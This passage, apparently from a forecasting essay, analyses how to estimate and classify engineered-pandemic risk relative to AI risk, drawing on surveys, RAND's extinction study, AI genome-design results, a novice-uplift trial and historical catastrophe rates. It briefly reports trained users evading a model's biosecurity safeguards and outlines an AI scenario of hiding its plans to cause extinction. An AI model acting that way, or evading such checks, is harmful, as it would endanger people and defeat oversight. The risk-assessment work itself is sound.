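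Safeguards can also be double-counted. In the scenario with the 1.25% risk, they remove 0.85 percentage points, of which some would come from AI companies and some from sellers of genetic material. If the AI specialist and the biosecurity specialist each subtract the whole 0.85 points, they count the same protection twice.

Classification can also change how deadly a forecaster assumes a catastrophe will be. Metaculus asks about AI and biological catastrophes separately. In October 2024, a Metaculus page by the user Tamay listed a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more, compared with 8% for a biological catastrophe. A forecaster who gave an AI-assisted global pandemic a 1% chance would put the chance of a loss that large at 0.65% using the AI figure, but 0.08% using the biological figure, for the same pandemic. The forecaster should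 estimate that pandemic's severity directly.

Asking for the total risk first avoids some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that asked about catastrophes from any cause as well as those from AI. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 15%, including 10% for one related to AI. A forecaster who uses the 15% as the total does not need to add a separate estimate for engineered pandemics, because the total already covers them.

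The AI share is less clear, because the institute describes the catastrophe both as "AI-related" and as "directly caused by AI". An attack carried out with a chatbot's help might fit only the looser description. The median expert attributed 67% of the total to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters who gave high shares said AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they found it hard to imagine one without it. Others rejected this and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. Part of the disagreement may be about attribution. If every laboratory uses AI, the fact that a laboratory that caused a pandemic used it is almost no evidence of whether the pandemic would have happened without AI.

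### The case for estimating misuse separately

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that catastrophes from AI under human control need their own estimate. Assuming somebody develops AGI by 2070, the essay estimates a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one from other AGI-related causes, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war that AI makes more likely. If those numbers are right, a forecaster who counts only loss of control misses about half of the 11.7% total.

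The calculation starts from two Metaculus forecasts: a 38% chance that the population falls by at least 10% within a five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible for such a catastrophe. Multiplying them gives about 17%. The essay then divides this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe, given AGI by that date.

To divide up the 26%, the essay sets out 16 scenarios that vary in how intense the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. It assigns each scenario a probability, a share of catastrophes due to loss of control, and a chance that humanity never recovers. Overall, it attributes 35% of AI catastrophes to loss of control and 65% to other causes. It estimates that humanity never recovers in about 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes, compared with 35% of the others,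 but the others are more common, so the two kinds contribute about equally to the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

The essay follows the choice rule and gives priority to AI in mixed cases. If a misaligned AI with its own aims damaged public debate so badly that people started a nuclear war, the catastrophe would count as loss of control. This approach keeps the two categories from overlapping and assigns attacks by humans with AI help to a definite category.

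The essay's numbers are much weaker than its argument for separating the categories. It uses single best guesses throughout and warns that a proper treatment of uncertainty could change the result. Dividing by 65% assumes that every AI catastrophe by 2100 would follow AGI by 2070. If some followed AGI developed in the 2080s, the 26% would be too high. The 46% comes from a question about AI failures, in a series that has a separate question about biological catastrophes. If the Metaculus forecasters counted AI-assisted pandemics as biological, the essay is dividing up a total that does not include them.

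A commenter on the essay doubted the biological part for a different reason. He thought the defences against an AI-assisted pandemic, such as early detection, quarantine and rapid vaccine production, would be much the same as against any other pandemic. He also thought it was unclear how AI short of superhuman ability could do the scariest things people had discussed. The essay argues that attackers would have an advantage over defenders, but offers little evidence. One of its authors conceded in reply that it would have been better to speak to some researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work.

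Even if the 6.0% estimate were reliable, it would not fill the gap in the 2020 forecast, because it combines pandemics with nuclear war, permanent tyranny and other dangers and gives no separate figure for pandemics. It also concerns AGI, while people could misuse weaker systems earlier. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a narrower estimate that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI made complex pathogens accessible to an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates and also gave significant help with planning an attack. This estimate is still for epidemics, but it specifies the attacker and AI's contribution, so a forecaster could list it in a separate row.

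### Pathogens in RAND's study of extinction from AI

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* treats pathogens as one of three means by which AI might kill everyone, alongside nuclear weapons and deliberate heating of the planet. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, wrote in Scientific American (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*) that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

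The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team was more guarded in its report, writing that it could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but that "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

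According to Vermeer, to cause human extinction an AI would need to have that goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating without human support. These requirements describe an AI acting against humanity, so the study provides little evidence about how much a chatbot would help a human attacker. They also make the pathogen scenario an AI risk under the choice rule, but it remains a biological risk under the mechanism rule. A forecaster who adds RAND's scenario to an estimate for all engineered pandemics may therefore count it twice.

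The team also found that none of its scenarios could plausibly lead to extinction unless someone intended it. If so, laboratory accidents add very little to the risk of extinction, and the choice rule's difficulty with them hardly matters for that forecast. It matters more for existential risk as a whole. The 2023 contest essay argues that losing 95% of the population could cause a lasting collapse, because survivors would have no fossil fuels they could extract without heavy machinery. Such a loss today would leave about 400 million people, far more than Vermeer thought the species needed to survive, but the essay's argument is about whether civilisation could recover.

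In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that an AI could take control without killing everyone first, then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. On this view, the catastrophe begins with the loss of control, so a pathogen released later would not count as a biological risk. A commenter replied that this changed the subject, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods capable of causing extinction.

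The same response quotes RAND as finding it plausible that "a variety of human actors" could carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in the future. AI would then not be a necessary cause of the attack. But RAND thought extinction would also require further action against isolated survivors, which human attackers might be unable to take as society collapsed. Under the necessary-cause rule, the same kind of attack could therefore count as a biological risk in a forecast of 10% deaths and as an AI risk in a forecast of extinction.

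## Checking which dangerous biological capabilities already exist

Under the 2020 participant's rule, a risk is conventional if it already had some chance of happening around 2020. Someone who repeats the forecast in December 2026 has to check what people have learned to do since then, and whether a capability counts as existing depends on the threshold used. A capability passes an existence threshold when somebody can make the agent at all, an access threshold when many people can make it, and a severity threshold when the agent could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe. An agent made by a specialist laboratory would pass the existence threshold, but it might fail the access threshold because nobody else could copy it for 20 years, or the severity threshold because it could never kill more than a few hundred people.

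Public evidence is best on whether a capability exists, since scientists usually publish what they make. It is worse on who has access to the capability, and worst on how severe the harm would be, which nobody can test safely. Governments also keep weapons work secret, so a capability may have passed any of these thresholds without outsiders knowing.

### Capabilities that existed before 2020

State weapons programmes and laboratory escapes both go back well before 2020. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about a much more exotic danger, but it notes that human error and equipment failure cause accidents fairly regularly, even in high-containment laboratories.

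Scientists had also published work on pathogens they had made more dangerous, sometimes unintentionally. Australian researchers looking for a way to control pests produced an animal virus that killed even vaccinated animals. In 2014 the United States imposed a moratorium on some research that gives viruses new abilities.

The Australian virus was more dangerous to its hosts than its natural relatives, so some advanced biotechnology had passed the existence threshold before 2020. But few groups had access to such technology. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a determined group, had failed to make an effective biological weapon. Under the participant's rule, the part of the biotechnology risk that comes from governments and skilled laboratories is therefore conventional.

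### What AI can design

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (US National Academies, March 2025) assessed how much AI tools trained on biological data add to the danger from three harmful uses. The expert committee concluded that available tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, though the harm would probably be local. It thought the tools might model some very specific features relevant to making an existing pathogen more virulent, but were limited by a lack of data and the complexity of the biology. It found no tool that could design a virus from scratch, and knew of no data that could train such a tool.

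The committee also pointed out that a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. AI tools did not necessarily make physical production easier, although better automated laboratories might in future.

Six months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The Decoder (2025) reports that they made and tested 302 of the designs. Of these, 16 (about 5%) produced working viruses, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. Brian Hie, one of the researchers, said AI had never generated a whole genome before. The work first appeared without peer review, and a journal later published it.

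This doesn't flatly contradict the National Academies. The researchers used a natural virus as a template, as Scientific American explains, so it is debatable whether they designed anything from scratch. The viruses also attack bacteria, not people. A presenter of RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) acknowledged that limit but still called the result a "powerful warning sign".

The committee expected its findings to become outdated. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the US government would watch for particular data and capabilities and reassess the risk when they appeared. One suggested trigger was an AI model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. The Stanford and Arc team showed that AI could generate one, but whether 16 successes in 302 attempts counts as "predictably" depends on the definition. Either way, the 2025 assessment is no longer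 good evidence that AI cannot write a working viral genome. The experiment did little to weaken the committee's separate point about physical production, since skilled scientists made the viruses.

Some descriptions of AI's abilities sound much more alarming. A summary from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, reproduced in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, states that AI "can already design novel biological threats". The National Academies agreed in 2025 that this is true of toxins. The claim is far stronger if "threats" means viruses that could cause a human pandemic, and the experiment with bacterial viruses does not establish that.

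### Whether AI lets novices do the work

Even if specialists can make a dangerous agent, the number of possible attackers depends on how much expertise the work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reduce that requirement. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus, with a harmless one as a stand-in.

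The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone and without a teacher.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect of language models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about a quarter of the success rate without language models to 2.6 times that rate.

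Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A small hindrance is therefore possible, but a fivefold benefit would be very surprising. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

In the researchers' own model, the benefit for the whole core sequence was only about 1.3, again with an interval that includes no benefit. A forecaster who multiplied the 1.4 by itself for each of three stages of an attack would get 2.7.

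The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored across four tasks, but this didn't lead to more people finishing the core sequence. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group's opinion of language models fell during the study.

The models of mid-2025 had therefore not given novices easy access to this kind of work, but that is only modest reassurance about the models of late 2026. SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary. Some of the novices' difficulty came from these mistakes, and newer models may make fewer of them. However, the trial gave everyone a working laboratory, which a real novice would have to find.

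### Developers' thresholds for their own models

AI companies also test whether their models have reached capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude model had reached the threshold for non-novel biological weapons but not for novel ones.

The non-novel level covers help with weapons that somebody already knows how to make, so it is mostly about who can make them. Because the novel level covers weapons that nobody has made before, it is also about whether such weapons can exist. Anthropic's judgment therefore gives a forecaster some reason to assume that more people might make a known agent, but no reason to add a new agent to the list.

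Anthropic's judgment is compatible with the novice trial. Anthropic was assessing a model about a year newer, and a company can reach such a judgment without anyone having made anything. A company also has a reason to be cautious and treat a doubtful case as over the threshold. Outsiders would learn more from a trial like Hong and colleagues' with a 2026 model.

Safeguards should limit what users can get from a model, but some people get round them. Anthropic reported in the same month that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the people involved were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm.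 The case is good evidence that trained people can evade safeguards, but a forecaster can learn little from it about how many of them want a weapon.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, November 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2, which covered more of a scientist's work. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it had to develop new computational methods. An outside company, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out by itself, in simulation and with harmless organisms. Tests like these can reveal help that a novice would never think to request. But a simulation leaves out the physical work, so even a perfect score would not show that the model could run a real laboratory.

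Some AI-risk scenarios need no human attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project by itself, obtained biological materials, created a dangerous biological agent in an unsupervised laboratory or released a pathogen. A forecaster who includes a pandemic caused by a rogue AI should still count it as a future-technology risk.

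### Mirror life

Nobody has made mirror-image bacteria. Adamala and colleagues, the 38 scientists who called for a halt to efforts to create them, thought in December 2024 that the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. They feared that mirror bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

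Later publications have mostly repeated the 2024 article's date. In February 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO), in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, stated that nobody had reported a mirror organism that could reproduce, and that the capability was still likely to be at least a decade away. WHO drew heavily on the 2024 article, so its estimate is hardly independent. "At least a decade" from December 2024 means no earlier than about the end of 2034, and repeating the phrase in February 2026 moves that date to 2036. The earlier date is the one to use unless somebody has found a reason for the delay.

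*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) cites experts who expect that mirror life could become possible "within the next few decades". That is consistent with the 2024 estimate but much vaguer, since it would allow for either 2035 or 2055.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* reports that laboratories have already built several of the basic components of mirror life, and warns that falling costs could widen the range of people who might try to build the rest. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also cites progress in AI as a reason mirror life is getting closer. But according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria. Kalra and colleagues are less reassured, noting that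 some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell.

Experts disagree about whether mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as the 2024 group feared. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports on a September 2025 workshop where one participant said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing and that views varied on how mirror cells would fare in natural environments. Another thought natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism that could reproduce. These were individual opinions, and the workshop did not seek consensus. Still, they make it hard to treat as settled whether mirror bacteria would meet the severity threshold.

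With most technologies, a forecaster can wait for signs that the capability is close and then revise the estimate. Kalra and colleagues think there would be few reliable warning signs of mirror life, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If so, a forecaster should give mirror life some probability before anyone creates it, even though it is still a future-technology risk.

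Of the examples, mirror life best supports the participant's original argument. A date of 2034 or later for mirror life falls at or after the participant's central dates for ASI, so a forecaster with the same timeline could reasonably expect ASI first.

### Where the line falls in December 2026

The table applies the three thresholds to the public evidence.

| Capability | Can anyone make it? | Who could make it? | Could it plausibly cause an existential catastrophe? |
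|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons of the kind states have developed | Yes, before 2020 | Governments; Aum Shinrikyo failed | Disputed, and some evidence is secret |
| Known pathogens modified to be more dangerous | Yes, before 2020 | Skilled laboratories; disputed for novices with AI | Disputed |
| AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria | Yes, since 2025 | A specialist team has done it | No direct route, since they don't infect people |
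| AI-designed viruses that could cause a human pandemic | Not publicly shown | Nobody known | Disputed |
| Pathogens made by an AI agent without human help | No public evidence | Nobody known | Disputed |
| Mirror-image bacteria | No | Nobody | Plausible to the 2024 group, disputed by others |

The state weapons and modified pathogens already counted as conventional risks in 2020, if the forecaster thinks they could cause the catastrophe in question. The clearest change since then is in what AI can design. In 2020, a forecaster could class every pathogen designed with AI help as a future technology. AI has since written working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, but an AI-designed virus that could cause a human pandemic is still a future technology, as far as is publicly known.

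Access is harder to classify because different groups gain it at different times. Well-equipped specialists have had it for a long time. Novices did not clearly gain much from mid-2025 AI, but Anthropic's September judgment suggests that later models can help more with known weapons. A forecaster could reasonably treat AI-assisted work by people with some training as a conventional risk in 2026, while remaining unsure about complete beginners.

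The newer evidence on AI has much less to do with severity. If more people can make a known pathogen, attacks may become more frequent, but the pathogen is no deadlier. Anyone who thought in 2020 that existing pathogens could not end civilisation has little reason to change their mind after the novice trial or the experiment with bacterial viruses. The low completion rate among undergraduates is also little reassurance to people who were already worried about state weapons.

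Severity remains disputed, but a forecaster can express that uncertainty as a probability. One who sees a 10% chance that present capabilities could cause an existential catastrophe can include that 10% in the calculation. The 2020 participant in effect set this probability to zero by leaving biotechnology out.

Once a dangerous biological capability exists, it rarely disappears, because people seldom forget how to make something, but the number of people with access to it can fall. In 2026, the United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which received "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If those rules work, fewer people may be able to make a dangerous agent in 2027 than in 2026, even with better AI.

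## Estimating biological risk from the historical record

A forecaster who knows which biological capabilities exist still has to estimate how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. The obvious starting point is the historical record, which can be used to estimate a background rate. This is the yearly chance of an event, inferred from how often it has happened and assuming that the chance stays roughly constant.

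The historical record supports much stronger conclusions about natural disease than about engineered pathogens. Insurers can use background rates for house fires because fires are common and their rate changes little from year to year. Human extinction, however, has never happened, and laboratories can now do things that none could in 1960.

### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Suppose humanity has the same chance m of going extinct each year. The chance of surviving N years is then

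(1 − m)ᴺ

If the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in a million, humanity would have had about an 82% chance of surviving for 200,000 years. If it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about 14%. At 1 in 10,000, the odds against survival would have been hundreds of millions to one, so anyone who proposes a natural risk that high has to explain how humanity survived.

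Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival so far to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They compared how likely 200,000 years of survival would be at different extinction rates. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, survival is a millionth as likely as it would be if the risk were negligible, so they consider it almost certain that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it is a tenth as likely, so they think the true rate is probably lower still. The probability that the rate is higher than 1 in 87,000 also depends on what someone believed before looking at the record, so it need not be 10%.

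The bound is tighter if the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago. The annual limit then falls from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000, the figure ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Over a century, that is about 1 in 8,700, which is close to Ord's estimate for natural pandemics. The survival of *Homo sapiens* alone can't support an estimate that low, because it only limits the risk to about 1 in 870 per century. Forecasters also have to count earlier humans or use other evidence, such as mammal extinction rates. The highest mammal estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species.

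One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so observers might always find a long record of survival, however high the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past.

In the simplest model, the capability is equally likely to arrive in any year, and the bias is small. Even if the capability normally takes billions of years to arrive, the 1 in 14,000 bound loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 bound to about 1 in 53,000. The bias is small because a species at high risk must develop science quickly or not at all. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that reached science would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000.

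Two of the other models, one in which the chance of success rises over time and one in which success takes several steps, give similar results unless early success is almost impossible. In the fourth model, the bound fails completely if science always takes the same time to develop, nearly 200,000 years. Every species able to ask the question would then have a record that long, whatever risk it had faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it leaves no room for luck. They also point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe. These seem good enough reasons to accept the bound, at least roughly.

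The historical upper bound on extinction risk applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, which excludes biological weapons. It still helps in estimating the risk from natural pandemics, even though modern life may have made them more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the annual risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

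The bound also applies only to extinction, not to a permanent collapse of civilisation, because civilisation did not exist for most of the 200,000 years.

### How little a short record can exclude

The same formula gives an upper bound for any event that has not happened yet. The 95% upper bound is the yearly chance at which n years without the event would have had only a 5% probability. For more than about 20 years, it is close to

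3/n

The table applies the exact formula to five records, using rough dates.

| Record | Years | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, without extinction | 200,000 | 0.0015% |
| Civilisation, without a permanent worldwide collapse | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| Documented state biological weapons programmes, without a global catastrophe | 80 | 3.7% |
| Genetic engineering, without a global catastrophe | 50 | 5.8% |
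| AI-written viral genomes, without a global catastrophe | 1 | 95% |

Fifty years of genetic engineering without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about 6% a year. Ruling out a rate as low as Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about 0.034% a year, would take almost 9,000 years without an existential catastrophe from an engineered pathogen.

These are upper bounds, and the true rates could be far lower. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be more likely than not if the annual rate were 1%, and practically certain if it were one in a billion, so a 50-year record does little to help a forecaster choose between the two.

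The calculation also assumes a constant rate. If ten times as many people could modify a pathogen in 2020 as in 1980, the earlier years are weaker evidence about today's risk than the later ones.

### Counting smaller catastrophes

Smaller disasters are common enough to count. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 11 events since 1500 that had each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. He estimated a chance of about 0.2% a year for events that killed at least 10%, because events ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare in the data.

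These rates cover every cause. Of the 17 events that met the 1% threshold in the whole list, which goes back well before 1500, four were epidemics, eight were famines and five were wars. If epidemics made up the same share after 1500, the rate would be about 0.5% a year for an epidemic that kills at least 1% of humanity and about 0.05% for one that kills at least 10%. A forecaster who used the full 2% for biology would overstate the historical rate of epidemics about fourfold, and would count wars twice if nuclear war were listed separately.

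The categories of catastrophe overlap. Steinhardt notes that disease, not war, caused most deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas, and that epidemics were often worst in populations already weakened by famine. Older records are also incomplete. The number of catastrophes appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that people recorded a larger share of the later ones.

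He also uses the record to argue against treating new technology as dangerous in itself. People have developed many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition, so a new one alone should not raise the forecast far above the historical rate. This is a good argument against fearing biotechnology only because it is unfamiliar, but a record with no events limits the risk only loosely. Even if 100 comparable technologies had caused no catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk from the next one would still be about 3%.

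Steinhardt thinks engineered pathogens differ from most other technologies. He recommends looking for inventions that resemble the historical causes of catastrophe, and engineered pathogens do, because they are new to their hosts and copy themselves. He adds that human design could produce something that evolution has not prepared people for. His argument gives forecasters a reason to put the risk from advanced biotechnology above the historical rate, but it doesn't include an estimate of how far above.

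### What four centuries of epidemics add

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers only disease. It measures an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The influenza of 1918–1920 killed 5.7 people per thousand each year, or about 1.7% of humanity in total.

"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" fits a curve to the intensities of epidemics from 1600 to 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and treatments had ended some of them. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so the model lets that rate change over time but assumes that the distribution of intensities stayed the same. Based on the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019, the paper estimates that an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza pandemic should now happen about once every 880 years, a 0.11%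 chance each year. Since 1600, that yearly chance has varied between 0.11% and 0.89%.

A conventional model with a constant rate gave a frequency of once every 235 years. Assuming a constant rate thus changed the estimate almost fourfold, even for natural disease and with centuries of data.

Marani and colleagues originally estimated a recurrence time of 400 years for an epidemic like that of 1918 and 59 years for one like COVID-19. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) raised these estimates to about 880 and 129 years. Forecasts that use the original figures overstate both risks by more than a factor of two.

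The curve has a long tail, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. In a conference abstract from before the correction, Marani and colleagues extended the tail to estimate that a pandemic would kill most of humanity more often than once every 12,000 years, or more than 0.8% a century, even if a vaccine or treatment arrived within a year. But killing most of humanity in a year would take an intensity nearly 90 times that of 1918, the most extreme event in their data. The estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape up to that intensity, which no epidemic on record can test.

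### From small attacks to extinction

Nearly all recorded deliberate attacks were small. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, in which the only deaths were the five caused by the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Histories of biological warfare list 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000, or about a 20% chance per year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved this to 10%, partly because most of the cases came before the treaty that bans biological weapons.

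"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" uses three methods to estimate the risk of extinction and describes the results as rough guesses at the order of magnitude. One method relies on an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford rather than on historical data. Participants gave a median 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.05% for a natural one. The survey covered extinction directly, but it recorded opinions, and nobody had checked how accurate the participants were as forecasters.

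Another method began with an earlier assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary" but meant to be very conservative.

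The third method used a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, that factor is about three. If the pattern held at every scale, about 1 in 70,000 attacks would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a disaster would end in extinction.

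They did the same for war, where the factor is about 2.6 and about 1 in 10,000 wars would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would be responsible for a death toll that high, and again a 10% chance of extinction afterwards.

| Method | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, spread evenly over the years to 2100 | 1 in 4,600 | 2.2% |
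| Laboratory research | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 710,000 | 0.014% |
| Power law for war | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% |

The highest yearly figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of such methods, also describes a wide gap between two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from influenza research. Both used a simple formula, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure. The results differed by a factor of more than 10 million because they were based on different approaches to the same history.

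The power law for terrorism also has problems. It compares large attacks with attacks that kill one person, so its annual risk estimate requires one lethal attack a year. The incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, including a separate list of biological crimes with a single death, suggest about one every 20 years. That rate would cut the risk to about 1 in 14 million a year. The model may also count injuries as deaths. Their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, which injured thousands of people but killed far fewer. The deadliest bioterrorist attack in their data killed five people, so the model extrapolates a billionfold beyond the data.

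Small differences in slope also matter a great deal when extrapolating this far. An event 1,000 times as large is 1,000 times as rare in Steinhardt's data, about 135 times as rare on Marani and colleagues' curve, 32 times as rare under the law for terrorism and 17 times as rare under the law for war. The slopes need not agree, since they describe different things, but a forecaster who applies one to engineered pandemics has no good reason to prefer it to the others.

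Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that this uncertainty should not reassure anyone. Suppose a model puts the risk at 1 in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The average risk is then about 11 in a million a year, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. But the answer depends on the 1%, and the same argument would make almost any imagined danger look serious, so anyone using it needs a specific reason to think the model might be wrong. For biology, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's reason is that advanced weapons may become much easier to build.

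### The gap between catastrophe and extinction

The estimates based on laboratory research and past attacks both depend on how often a very large disaster becomes an existential one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no data on this. They assumed 1 in 10,000 for laboratory pandemics, and assuming 1 in 100 instead would have made that estimate 100 times as high.

Extending a power law to events that kill everyone would not solve the problem. A pandemic that kills everyone causes only about 1% more deaths than one that kills 99% of people, so the law for terrorism makes the two almost equally likely. In practice the difference is enormous, because the less deadly pandemic leaves about 80 million survivors, many of them presumably in the places that are hardest to reach. The law is based on the number of deaths, but extinction depends on how many people survive and what happens to them.

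Sceptics have good reasons to think that the last part of the scale, up to extinction, is the hardest to reach. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list several themselves. A disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and get past detection, treatment and other countermeasures. Natural selection may also act against the deadliest pathogens. Some sceptics add that a small group in a well-stocked bunker could outlast the disease.

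The historical record offers some evidence both for and against the view that disease could cause human extinction. Diseases that arrived with Europeans killed an estimated 98% of the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, but a loss on that scale today would still leave about 160 million people. Disease has occasionally wiped out whole species, mostly amphibians but also a species of rat on Christmas Island. The rat's extinction is limited evidence about humans, who live across the world and can make vaccines.

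The usual reply is that a deliberate attacker need not follow the historical pattern. Ord fears an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, and such a person could plan around the defences that have protected people in the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie account for this in their calculations by assuming that better health systems would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the existential risk by only 1%, because the weapon's designers would probably have tried to defeat medical countermeasures.

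This is a strong reason not to treat the death tolls of past epidemics as a limit. But so far, groups that wanted to kill everyone have lacked the means, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to build a weapon that could end humanity.

The reply also weakens their own estimates. If future attackers differ so much from past ones that the old pattern no longer applies, extending that pattern gives a number for a different kind of attack. The true risk could be higher or lower, so the number is not a cautious minimum.

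### Which biological risks have a usable background rate

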